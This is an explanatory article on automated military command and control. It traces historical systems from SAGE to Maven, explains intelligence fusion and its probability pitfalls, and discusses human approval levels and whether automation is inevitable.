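# Automated military command and control: how AI fuses intelligence, drafts plans and transmits orders, and whether its spread is inevitable

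## What is command and control, and which parts can software do?

Command and control is the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over military forces. The term covers the commanders who give orders, the staffs who prepare them, and the procedures, radios and computers that move information up the hierarchy and instructions back down. Automated command and control uses software, much of it now with artificial intelligence, to do part of this work: combining reports into a picture of the battlefield, proposing plans, writing orders and sending them out.

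Armed forces have used computers for parts of command and control since the Cold War, and software now covers more of the steps at once. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), which the company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that by early 2026 Maven was licensed to every US combatant command, a top-level headquarters responsible for a region or a specialised task. The study also mentions Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and experiments in China. Russia has reportedly begun to field a system called Svod, the main case in *The Autonomous Conductor?*, a spring 2026 article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares.

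Supporters of these systems want faster and better-informed decisions, while critics fear that people will end up approving what they have no time to examine. People in this dispute often conflate the spread of software that helps people decide with the removal of human approval before an action, though either can happen without the other. Most public data on how well the software performs comes from the armed forces that use it and the companies that sell it.

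### One report up, one order down

A military hierarchy consists of levels called echelons. In the US Army, a company has one or two hundred soldiers, a battalion has several companies, a division has well over ten thousand soldiers, and a corps has several divisions.

Suppose a drone operator with an infantry battalion sees six howitzers under trees, fifteen kilometres behind the enemy's front line. The operator reports the sighting, with its location and time. At the battalion's command post, the intelligence staff ask whether anyone else has seen the guns, whether they could be decoys, and whether they are the battery that shelled the battalion the night before. A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather and check information for a commander, work out options, write orders and monitor the results. They do not have the commander's legal power to enforce an order.

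The battalion's mortars cannot reach the guns, so its staff send the report up through the brigade to the division. The division's staff compare it with satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, rank the guns against the division's other targets, find out which artillery unit has the range and the shells, and check where friendly troops and civilians are. They then make a recommendation to the commander, or to an officer who can decide on the commander's behalf. If it is approved, an order goes down to an artillery battalion and on to a firing battery, with the target, the time and the ammunition. The battery fires, and the drone operator looks again and sends up a new report. Information also moves sideways, for instance to a neighbouring brigade whose helicopters are about to cross the airspace the shells will pass through.

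The definitions in *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, divide this chain in two. Command is a commander's lawful authority over subordinates, by rank or appointment, and it carries responsibility for what they do. Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends, and it includes collecting, processing, displaying, storing and passing on information. Nearly everything the two staffs did about the howitzers was control, but the approval was command.

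Control depends largely on things that people can measure, such as rates of march, stocks of shells and the range of weapons, which computers handle well. Command, in the Army's account, is personal: "an individual person commands, not an organization or a headquarters". Commanders may delegate authority to deputies and staff officers, but they remain responsible for the result. That rule does not settle how much of the thinking behind an order can come from a machine. The Army counts decision making as part of command, and by it means choosing a course of action, a candidate plan that states which units do what, where, when and with what means. So a commander who picks one of three candidate plans has made the decision, even if a program produced all three.

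Plans go out of date quickly, so an order gives the commander's intent as well as a task. The intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end, clear enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. For example, the division may want the howitzers silenced because a brigade will cross a river at dawn. If the guns move at midnight, an artillery commander who knows about the crossing can start hunting for them at once, while one who has only a grid reference has to ask what to do.

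Mission command builds on this by having superiors state the result they want and leave the method to subordinates. The U.S. Army traces the idea to Prussian reformers who saw, after a defeat by Napoleon, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. How much freedom subordinates get depends on the operation. An air assault needs tighter control from above because many units must time their actions exactly, while a pursuit leaves far more to the officer on the spot. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the Army had also used "mission command" as a name for its information systems, and that it stopped doing so in its 2019 manual because the double meaning confused people.

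### Why armed forces want to decide faster

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision making in combat as a repeating cycle: observe, orient, decide, act (the "OODA loop"). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) traces the model to air combat in the Korean War. In the howitzer example, the drone operator observes, and the staffs orient by working out what the sighting means, given everything else they know. The commander decides, the battery acts, and the operator looks again, which restarts the cycle.

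Speed matters because the enemy is also making decisions and acting on them. Gun crews move after firing because their fire reveals their position. If they move every thirty minutes, and the report, the checks, the decision and the order take fifty, the shells land on an empty wood even though nobody in the chain made a mistake. Saving ten minutes would still be too little, but saving twenty-five would let the shells land before the guns move.

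Pentagon officials, who want to link the sensors and weapons of all the US services, make the same argument on a larger scale. The Congressional Research Service's briefing on the plan, *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)*, reports their forecast that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or possibly seconds. Analyzing the situation and issuing orders now takes days.

Boyd's cycle rewards accuracy as well as speed, since a commander who misreads the situation and acts quickly only shells the wrong place sooner. Not every decision is urgent, either. The howitzers will be gone in half an hour, but a decision to open a second front can usually wait overnight while people debate it. Project Ploughshares asks whether a faster tempo is necessary in a given context, or whether it comes from what the researcher Zena Assaad calls a "fabricated fear of falling behind".

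Software can shorten any stage of the loop, but Drinkall thinks it matters which stage. He distinguishes systems that help people observe and orient from systems that help them decide by suggesting courses of action. TITAN, a US Army ground station that gathers and displays sensor data, is an example of the first kind, and Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, is an example of the second. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a tool that only displays information still lists some targets above others, and a tired officer may not scroll down to see them all.

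### Six functions of a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gathers data, presents it, recommends actions and may help carry them out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no single clear definition in the literature, and describe such a system as performing all six of the following functions.

| Function | What the software does | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects data of many kinds and connects them in one store, updated in near real time | Drone images, unit positions, weather and supply reports go into the same database |
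| Generate | Produces information to suit one user's job | A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupply |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | The software writes a fragmentary order, a short order that changes part of an order already in force |
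| Share | Gives other authorised users the same information, with filters | The software removes material that a recipient has no clearance to see |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | Maven passes fire orders to the system through which the US Army and Marine Corps direct artillery, and nobody retypes them |

The list does not include deciding, though "generate" comes close. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software that shows an artillery officer at a corps which threats are likely, which deserve priority and which units are best able to engage them. An officer who accepts all of that has made a decision whose whole content came from the software. The two researchers also used Maven as their baseline, so Maven's fit with the list is not independent evidence that its six items are the right ones.

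In ammunition supply, the other functions depend on the first. US artillery units report their stocks, and their expected needs for up to 72 hours ahead, in status reports that have a reputation for gaps and errors. Planners then reconcile the figures by voice, email and spreadsheet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven take in this information directly and keep a draft ammunition order up to date, ready for a commander to review and send. No such system exists yet, and they expect the programming to be easier than getting the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets at individual units.

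### Four levels of delegation

What software produces is one matter, and what a person must do before it takes effect is another. There are four levels of delegation.

1. The software advises. It offers information or a recommendation, and a person has to turn that into action. The warning to the logistics planner about ammunition is an example.
2. The software drafts for approval. It prepares the complete action, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Maven transfers target data and fire orders to artillery units in this way.
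3. The software acts unless a human stops it. Operators of the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis can switch on a mode in which the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, while the crew watches and can override it.
4. The software acts without a chance to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article of July 2026, cites Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects enemy radars and attacks them with no further decision by an operator.

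Strictly speaking, a human approves an action only if it cannot happen without their decision, which is the case only when software advises or drafts. When software acts unless someone stops it, silence counts as consent. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to work this way as far as possible, reporting what they intend to do and then doing it unless their commander forbids it. But a commander who allows this has usually trained with the subordinate and can hold him accountable afterwards, whereas with a program the commander has to rely on test results.

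The right to stop an action is also useful only if there is time to use it. In its 2012 rules, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised weapons to select targets, other than people, for local defence against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming numbers. Crews have the least time to object during such attacks.

One system can automate different tasks to different degrees. Maven takes in position reports continuously, without a person approving each one. It can also suggest which artillery unit should engage a target, but a human must approve the fire order before it goes out. So the claim that a human is "in the loop" means little unless the task is specified. The person approving a fire order will not catch a false position that entered the database an hour earlier unless they go back and check it.

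The level is also partly a matter of choice. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", who supervises while the drone runs the mission and can step in if something goes wrong. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage a target. The drone therefore reportedly operates under tighter human control than it technically needs. Presumably a user could relax that rule by changing software and procedures, without buying a new aircraft.

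### Autonomous weapons and automated headquarters

Patriot, Harpy and Altius are weapons, and most public argument about military AI has concerned weapons. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the full definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon can officially be "autonomous" whether or not anyone had a chance to intervene.

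An automated headquarters turns reports into estimates, plans and orders, and it may never release a weapon. It can exist without autonomous weapons, and they can be used without it. A staff with paper maps can order the launch of an autonomous weapon such as the Harpy, and a headquarters where software ranks every target and drafts every order can direct guns that soldiers load and fire by hand. A fault in an autonomous weapon can cause it to misidentify the target in front of it, while a faulty estimate at a division affects every unit that works from it.

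American policy on military autonomy focuses on weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The department's standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It is unclear how planning software fits under the directive, as Just Security observed after a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, also focuses on weapons. Its job is to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon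 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

An artillery crew shelling howitzers in a wood never sees them and fires at coordinates. Suppose software matched the reports, ranked the target and drafted the order, and an officer approved it after a glance. Soldiers would still load and fire the guns, and no autonomous weapon would be involved. The crew couldn't tell whether the howitzers were decoys, so that check would depend on what people at headquarters did before sending the order.

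## What happened when armed forces tried to automate command before?

Armed forces have been trying to use computers to turn sensor reports into orders since at least the 1950s. Some of the early systems cost billions of dollars and ran for years. Writers now cite them both for and against the claim that automated command is inevitable.

### SAGE: an air defence network for North America

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force feared that bombers would carry such weapons to American cities. Existing air defences coped badly with fast or low-flying aircraft. An Air Force committee under the scientist George Valley recommended that radars send their data automatically to a central computer, which would track a raid and help control the weapons sent against it. This recommendation led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). According to MITRE's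 *The SAGE Story*, the full system had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and 3 higher-level combat centres.

A small computer at each radar site sent readings over dedicated telephone lines to a much larger one at the nearest direction centre. Operators there watched the aircraft on consoles and pointed a light gun at a dot to give it an identification number. The computer helped them track and identify intruders and, if necessary, intercept them, which is why the system was called "semi-automatic". The Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts the cost at over $10 billion, or more than $70 billion in 2000 dollars. MITRE reports that SAGE took more money and more people than the Manhattan Project.

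SAGE became fully operational in 1963. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE had not been designed to stop. The Air Force kept the system until the 1980s, but no Soviet raid ever tested it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked in war.

SAGE's by-products outlasted the system. Engineers on the project invented magnetic-core memory to make its computer more reliable. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded Lincoln Laboratory to develop the system, and MITRE began in 1958 as a spin-off to finish the engineering. Volmar (2019) found in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that the Air Force started nearly two dozen other command systems in the late 1950s, most of which descended from SAGE.

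In Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, the historian Paul Edwards argues that academic scientists and engineers took the initiative, and that military money and world events then drove it on. This matters for the question of inevitability because, if he is right, the most expensive early system began with people who had a new kind of computer and were looking for problems it could solve.

### Igloo White and the ten-year forecast

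Scientists also supplied the idea for the next large attempt. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping the flow of soldiers and supplies to the south. A group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors instead. Their study, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, estimated that the part covering Laos might be ready in about a year and cost about $800 million a year to run.

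The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, thought it "highly theoretical", because no fence would hold unless soldiers covered it with fire. McNamara went ahead anyway. The ground barrier in Vietnam was never finished, but the Air Force built the Laotian part, Igloo White, and ran it from 1967 to 1972.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Most detected engine noise, voices or ground vibrations. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each signal to a position on a map. Analysts could use the order in which sensors went off to work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where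 it would be. Strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes.

It is less clear how much of the attack itself the computers ran. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World*, Edwards writes that the computers could release the bombs while the pilot merely watched. But Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an airborne command post that controlled the strikes, and gunships that found most of their own targets.

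The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. Senate staff pointed out that the last figure exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 per cent, an arbitrary discount that would leave 5,000 of the 20,000. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, but he concluded only that they were a reasonable starting point for discussion.

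The claims also cover every strike on the trail, and the published data does not show which trucks the sensors found. So Edwards's estimate that Igloo White cost about $100,000 for each truck destroyed is very rough. He estimates that the whole programme cost nearly $1 billion a year.

North Vietnamese troops soon learned what set off the sensors. They played recordings of truck engines, hung up containers of urine to trigger the chemical sensors and drove animals along the trail. Frogs and thunder also caused false alarms. Analysts in Thailand saw targets as moving marks on a screen. If a mark disappeared after an attack, the attack might have set a truck on fire or smashed a tape recorder, or a driver might have switched off his engine. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks travelled the whole length of the trail undetected to join an offensive in the south.

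Sensors worked better for a smaller task. When North Vietnamese forces besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, commanders diverted equipment meant for the ground barrier to the base's defence. Even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier, agreed that the equipment tracked the enemy well.

By October 1969 Westmoreland was Army chief of staff and had become enthusiastic about automation. In *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. He said that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield" and cited the new sensors in Vietnam as evidence. Just Security compares his forecast to cold fusion, which always seems about to arrive.

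### VRYAN: a computer model of an American attack

The Soviet security service, the KGB, tried to automate the judgement of whether an enemy is about to attack, which a country's leaders usually make. Its computer model, VRYAN, was named after the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The model compared the overall strength of the two superpowers. A US government report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* describes a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements. A worldwide intelligence operation, usually called RYAN, looked for signs that the Americans were preparing to strike.

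According to a 1988 US intelligence estimate, KGB analysts believed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. A finding that the Soviet Union was falling behind therefore counted as a warning of attack, whatever the Americans were doing.

In early 1981 a KGB estimate, prepared with a computer program, concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. That May KGB head Yuri Andropov told a closed meeting of officers that Washington was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer 1997), treats the exact cause of the Soviet alert as unknown, so the computer estimate may have been only one influence among several. In November Moscow sent its stations abroad their first instructions on which signs of an attack to look for, and in January 1982 it told them to give this work high priority. The KGB also received money for 300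 new posts, according to East German documents that Unredacted (2014) describes.

Officers now had to find the signs. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, said these included supplies in American blood banks and the whereabouts of political and military leaders. Headquarters judged officers on the information they brought in, he said, so they had a reason to report something even when nothing was happening, and the resulting data was "just bogus".

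A former KGB officer in Washington recalled that information from RYAN went into the daily briefing books of the Politburo, whose fear had prompted the search. Leaders received the signs of an attack they had asked for, which made it seem sensible to ask for more. According to the 1988 estimate, the model's results may have added to the alarm at KGB headquarters. No one could check the model against experience, because no American surprise attack had ever taken place.

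Sources disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. According to a 1987 US estimate, the top leaders on the whole did not see a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reviewed the evidence in 1990 and criticised American analysts for dismissing the fear too confidently. Soviet documents are scarce, but those published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in late 1983.

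VRYAN could not launch anything, and it was separate from the satellite warning system whose false alarm Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983. It only advised leaders, but they still had to base their decisions on its output and its operators' reports. East German notes from the period suggest that some users worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over the system. Yet *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that KGB experts were still explaining a new system of attack indicators to their East German colleagues in August 1984.

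### From Strategic Computing to JADC2

In the early 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which lasted a decade and cost about a billion dollars. One of its main parts was a battle-management system for the US Navy. It was meant to use expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, to help commanders interpret a changing battle, plan and compare options. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022), an essay for the website War on the Rocks, reports mixed results. The initiative generally fell short of its promises about artificial intelligence because of technical obstacles and a lack of money.

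The US Army tried again in the late 1990s with the Future Combat System, meant to link vehicles, robots and soldiers through one command network. Its slogan was "see first, understand first, act first". In a 2012 assessment, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, largely judged the programme a failure and blamed rushed schedules and shifting goals, among other things. The whole design also depended on a common operating picture, a shared display of friendly and enemy positions, but the software had trouble combining sensor data into one automatically.

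The Pentagon's plan to link all the services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), grew out of the same ambition. Each service contributed to it, the Air Force through its Advanced Battle Management System. At that system's first demonstration, in Florida in December 2019, aircraft, a destroyer and ground radars shared data about simulated cruise missiles.

The Army tested related software in Germany in August 2020. A program called Prometheus searched satellite images for targets, and another, SHOT, matched them to available weapons. The results went to the Army's artillery system, where commanders chose whether to fire. Klare (2020), in *The Pentagon's Next Project*, predicted that commanders in a real war might leave everything to the machines, and that generals would eventually have little to do but watch. The test can't show whether these predictions are right, because the commanders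 had time to think.

By 2022 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was speaking of "irreversible momentum" towards JADC2. But Reynolds found that the work consisted mostly of cloud computing and of getting the services' systems to exchange data, though the detailed plan was secret. The Pentagon had trouble buying even the cloud computing. It cancelled a $10 billion contract in 2021 after a competitor protested, and in December 2022 it divided a replacement among Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which had withdrawn from the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018. In February 2024 an Air Force general warned that the next phase of JADC2 could not start because Congress had passed only stopgap budgets, which did not pay for new programmes. The Army has since begun to replace its own command software with a system called Next Generation Command and Control.

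### Is automated command only late?

Someone who believes automated command is inevitable can accept all these failures and say the forecasts were wrong only about the date. On this view, SAGE was already obsolete when it was deployed, but its laboratories, engineers and networks were available to whoever tried next, and Strategic Computing ran into technical limits that later hardware could remove. Reynolds, who is sceptical of the whole tradition, accepts that computers, training data and machine learning have improved greatly since then. Westmoreland's forecast of constant battlefield surveillance no longer sounds fanciful. Scharre says drones over the front in Ukraine now make it very hard to gather troops for an attack unseen.

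The history also suggests that disappointing results do not stop the spending. Igloo White was officially a success, credited with destroying up to 90 per cent of the equipment sent along the trail. Edwards argues that the system produced such statistics as much as it produced the bombing, and that they helped the dream of remote control survive the war. Reynolds finds the same hopes of seeing everything and deciding faster in programme after programme. This pattern is good evidence that armed forces will keep buying such systems, but weaker evidence that the systems will work.

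Sceptics can reply that better computers address only part of what went wrong. A faster processor would not have made KGB officers' reports true. The North Vietnamese would have found better sensors harder to fool, but they would still have had strong reason to try.

Organisation can also get worse as the technology improves. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Edwards quotes, argues that new communications and computers made it practical to run distant wars from Washington. During the bombing of North Vietnam, McNamara's office chose individual targets and specified the qualifications of pilots. Van Creveld calls the resulting failures to understand events in the field "information pathologies". Earnest (1990) similarly concluded in *The C3 legacy* that, over more than thirty years, the Pentagon had repeatedly tried and failed to design its command systems from the top down as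 one integrated whole.

This argument is stronger against a single system meant to monitor and direct the whole battle than against smaller tools. The sensors at Khe Sanh helped because the defenders knew roughly where the enemy was and could act on the warning themselves. A list of famous failures also leaves out software that worked well and drew little attention as a result. Even so, an automated system can shape decisions for a long time without being accurate. Igloo White ran for about five years, and the KGB extended RYAN despite its allies' doubts.

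People also made choices at each stage. McNamara imposed the barrier over the objections of his most senior officers, and a later Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, cancelled its ground half in 1969.

None of these programmes shows that human approval tends to disappear as the software improves. SAGE kept operators at the consoles, VRYAN sent warnings to leaders who made their own decisions, and commanders in the German test could reject what the software proposed. Igloo White went furthest towards removing human approval, if Edwards is right about the bombs, and the Air Force had that capability more than fifty years ago.

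## How does a network turn many sensor reports into one picture?

Intelligence fusion, which was a major difficulty for the Future Combat System's software, means combining reports from different sources into one estimate of what is where and what it is doing. It is difficult because each sensor captures something different. Radar may measure a vehicle's distance to within a few metres but show almost nothing about its type. A camera shows the type but fails in cloud, and an intercepted radio call may reveal only that a unit is somewhere in a valley.

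In the 1980s a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence research body, divided fusion into levels, and engineers still use a revised version. The examples in the table are about a heavy vehicle that may carry missiles.

| JDL level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Is there anything in the raw data? | A bright patch stands out in a radar image |
| 1: object | What is it, where is it and where is it going? | A heavy vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, is driving north |
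| 2: situation | How do the objects relate to each other? | The launcher, a radar and a command truck form one battery |
| 3: impact | What could happen next? | The battery could hit an airfield |
| 4: process refinement | What should the sensors look at next? | A drone leaves its patrol to look at the vehicle again |

The levels need not run in order. A system can send the drone for another look (level 4) before anyone has identified the vehicle (level 1).

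### Finding an object and following it

Detection turns raw data into a claim that something is there. A computer-vision model gives each part of an image a score and reports the parts that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real vehicles but also flags more sheds and boulders, so whoever sets it has to decide whether it is worse to miss a vehicle or to report one that isn't there.

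The model learns from images people have labelled. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, runs such models on the imagery it collects. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director until November 2025, stressed in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that humans have to train the machine "to ensure that it's right".

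Software then has to determine whether two reports concern the same object, a step called association. Suppose a drone reports a parked truck with a typical error of 50 metres, and a satellite reports a truck 300 metres away with a typical error of 200 metres. The combined error is √(50² + 200²), or about 206 metres. The 300-metre gap is about one and a half times that, so this may well be one truck. A gap of a kilometre, nearly five times the combined error, would almost certainly mean two trucks, unless a single truck had driven that distance between the reports, which would take two minutes at 30 kilometres an hour.

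If the software wrongly merges two trucks, one disappears from the map, and if it wrongly splits one truck into two, someone may waste a missile on a truck that doesn't exist. On a crowded road, several ways of matching reports to vehicles can fit equally well, so some programs keep them all and drop those that don't fit later reports.

Tracking joins the sightings of an object into a path. A common method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the object should be when the next report arrives, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the prediction has a typical error of 200 metres and the measurement one of 50, the filter gives the measurement about 94 per cent of the weight. The uncertainty grows between reports. After a quarter of an hour, a vehicle that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within ten kilometres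 of its last reported position.

Intelligence agencies say they keep "custody" of an object for as long as they can follow it. Whitworth said in Via Satellite's *Show Daily 2025 Day 2 Issue* (2025) that NGA was keeping custody of things it had not followed before.

### What one alert is worth

Classification assigns a type to the object. Suppose that 1 per cent of the heavy vehicles in an area are missile launchers. A sensor flags 90 per cent of launchers, but it also flags 5 per cent of other vehicles by mistake. Among 10,000 vehicles there are 100 launchers, of which the sensor flags 90, and 9,900 other vehicles, of which it flags 495. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer:

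P(launcher | alert) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

An officer who hears that the sensor detects 90 per cent of launchers may assume that a flagged vehicle has a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher, which is about six times the true probability.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A launcher is 18 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the sensor (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so an alert multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99. If a second sensor of the same quality also flags the vehicle, and the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the odds rise 18-fold again, to 324 to 99, or about a 77 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

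But if the second report merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 15 per cent, because a copy arrives whether the original alert was right or wrong. Software that treats the copy as new evidence, a mistake known as double counting, will show 77 per cent, and another copy will raise that to 98 per cent.

Duplicate reports are easy to miss. A drone's sighting may reach a division directly, again in a brigade's summary, and a third time from an ally who read the summary, each time with a different author, format and time. To recognise the repeats, software needs a record of which sensor made the original observation and when, and of which earlier reports each new one draws on. Every summary and translation has to preserve that record.

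Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Two computer-vision models that learned from the same images may both mistake the same kind of fuel tanker for a launcher. If the second model still flags 90 per cent of launchers, but also flags 60 per cent of the vehicles that wrongly set off the first, its alert raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher only from 15 to about 21 per cent. The KGB officers who collected signs of an American attack had a similar problem, because they all worked from the same instructions.

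According to ExecutiveGov (2025), Whitworth acknowledged that a threat the models predict needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president on it. The arithmetic suggests that whether the corroborating reports are independent matters at least as much as how many there are.

The result also depends on the starting figure. At a known missile base, where perhaps one heavy vehicle in five is a launcher, a single alert raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher to 82 per cent. On a motorway where the share is one in a thousand, the same alert raises it to less than 2 per cent. Someone has to supply the starting figure, usually from earlier intelligence, so a mistake in an old assessment can distort the probabilities the software calculates from new reports.

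### From objects to intentions

Software infers what a group of objects is doing by comparing their positions and movements with known patterns. A launcher parked near a radar, a command truck and a reload vehicle probably belongs to a missile battery. If the vehicles leave their shelters together, the battery may be preparing to fire, or just to move.

Such inferences are harder to learn than shapes because a model can't train on thousands of recorded preparations for a surprise attack, as it can on labelled pictures of trucks. Defense Daily's *NGA Director Outlines AI Effort For Warning Indicators* reports that NGA under Whitworth was still moving towards a program called ASPEN, meant to help it warn of threats based on changes in behaviour worldwide. Whitworth called warning a larger mission than targeting because it is global.

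Where to look next depends partly on which observation could change a decision. After one alert, the vehicle in the example has a 15 per cent chance of being a launcher. Another independent look will raise that to 77 per cent if the sensor flags the vehicle again, and cut it to about 2 per cent if it does not. Sending a drone to check a vehicle already at 98 per cent would be less useful. But if the software keeps sending drones to places that have already produced alerts, it will find more there, and other parts of the map may look empty only because nobody has checked them.

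Analysts' time is scarce too. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, described the agency's process in June 2026. Computer vision first helps an analyst choose which images to look at, and the analyst then interprets them. NGA feeds the analyst's observations back into its AI systems. If the model wrongly ranks an image low, an analyst may therefore never see it and correct the error.

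### How Maven builds its picture

Two related systems share the name Maven. NGA Maven recognises objects in imagery and video, while the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command software, combines those detections with much other data. The most detailed public description of the Palantir system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

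US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. Sources relevant to targeting include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in incompatible formats. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said people had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

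Image recognition addresses a different shortage, that of analysts' time. A technology chief at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. NGA's models search images first, and potential targets appear in yellow boxes on a Maven user's screen. The user can then confirm or correct the labels.

Maven keeps the results in a knowledge base, which translates each feed into common kinds of entry and links them. The entry for a vehicle might link to its position, the images that show it and the unit it belongs to. A map displays the entries, and CSIS writes that this one interface "fuses all available sources". That could mean only that the map shows the feeds as layers, which saves an analyst from switching screens but leaves someone to decide whether two symbols represent the same truck. It could also mean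 that the software helps match the reports, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include connecting and correlating data among the functions of such software. Neither account explains how Maven avoids counting a repeated report twice.

Maven also matches weapons to targets. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that the software has detected. An algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

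Officials have confirmed the image recognition, the combined display and the weapon matching. Other claims rest on Palantir's own material. Its documents describe a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield for every user. In March 2026 the company also published an example in which Maven took in detections from another firm's AI system.

Some widely repeated numbers have weaker support. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports, without citing a source, that the software nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour. Press coverage in 2024 had described that rate as something the system might make possible.

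A successful demonstration doesn't show how often a system makes mistakes. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour or judgement, but the evidence it offers is about speed and staffing, including the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000. These figures don't measure how many of the software's labels were correct.

### What language models add

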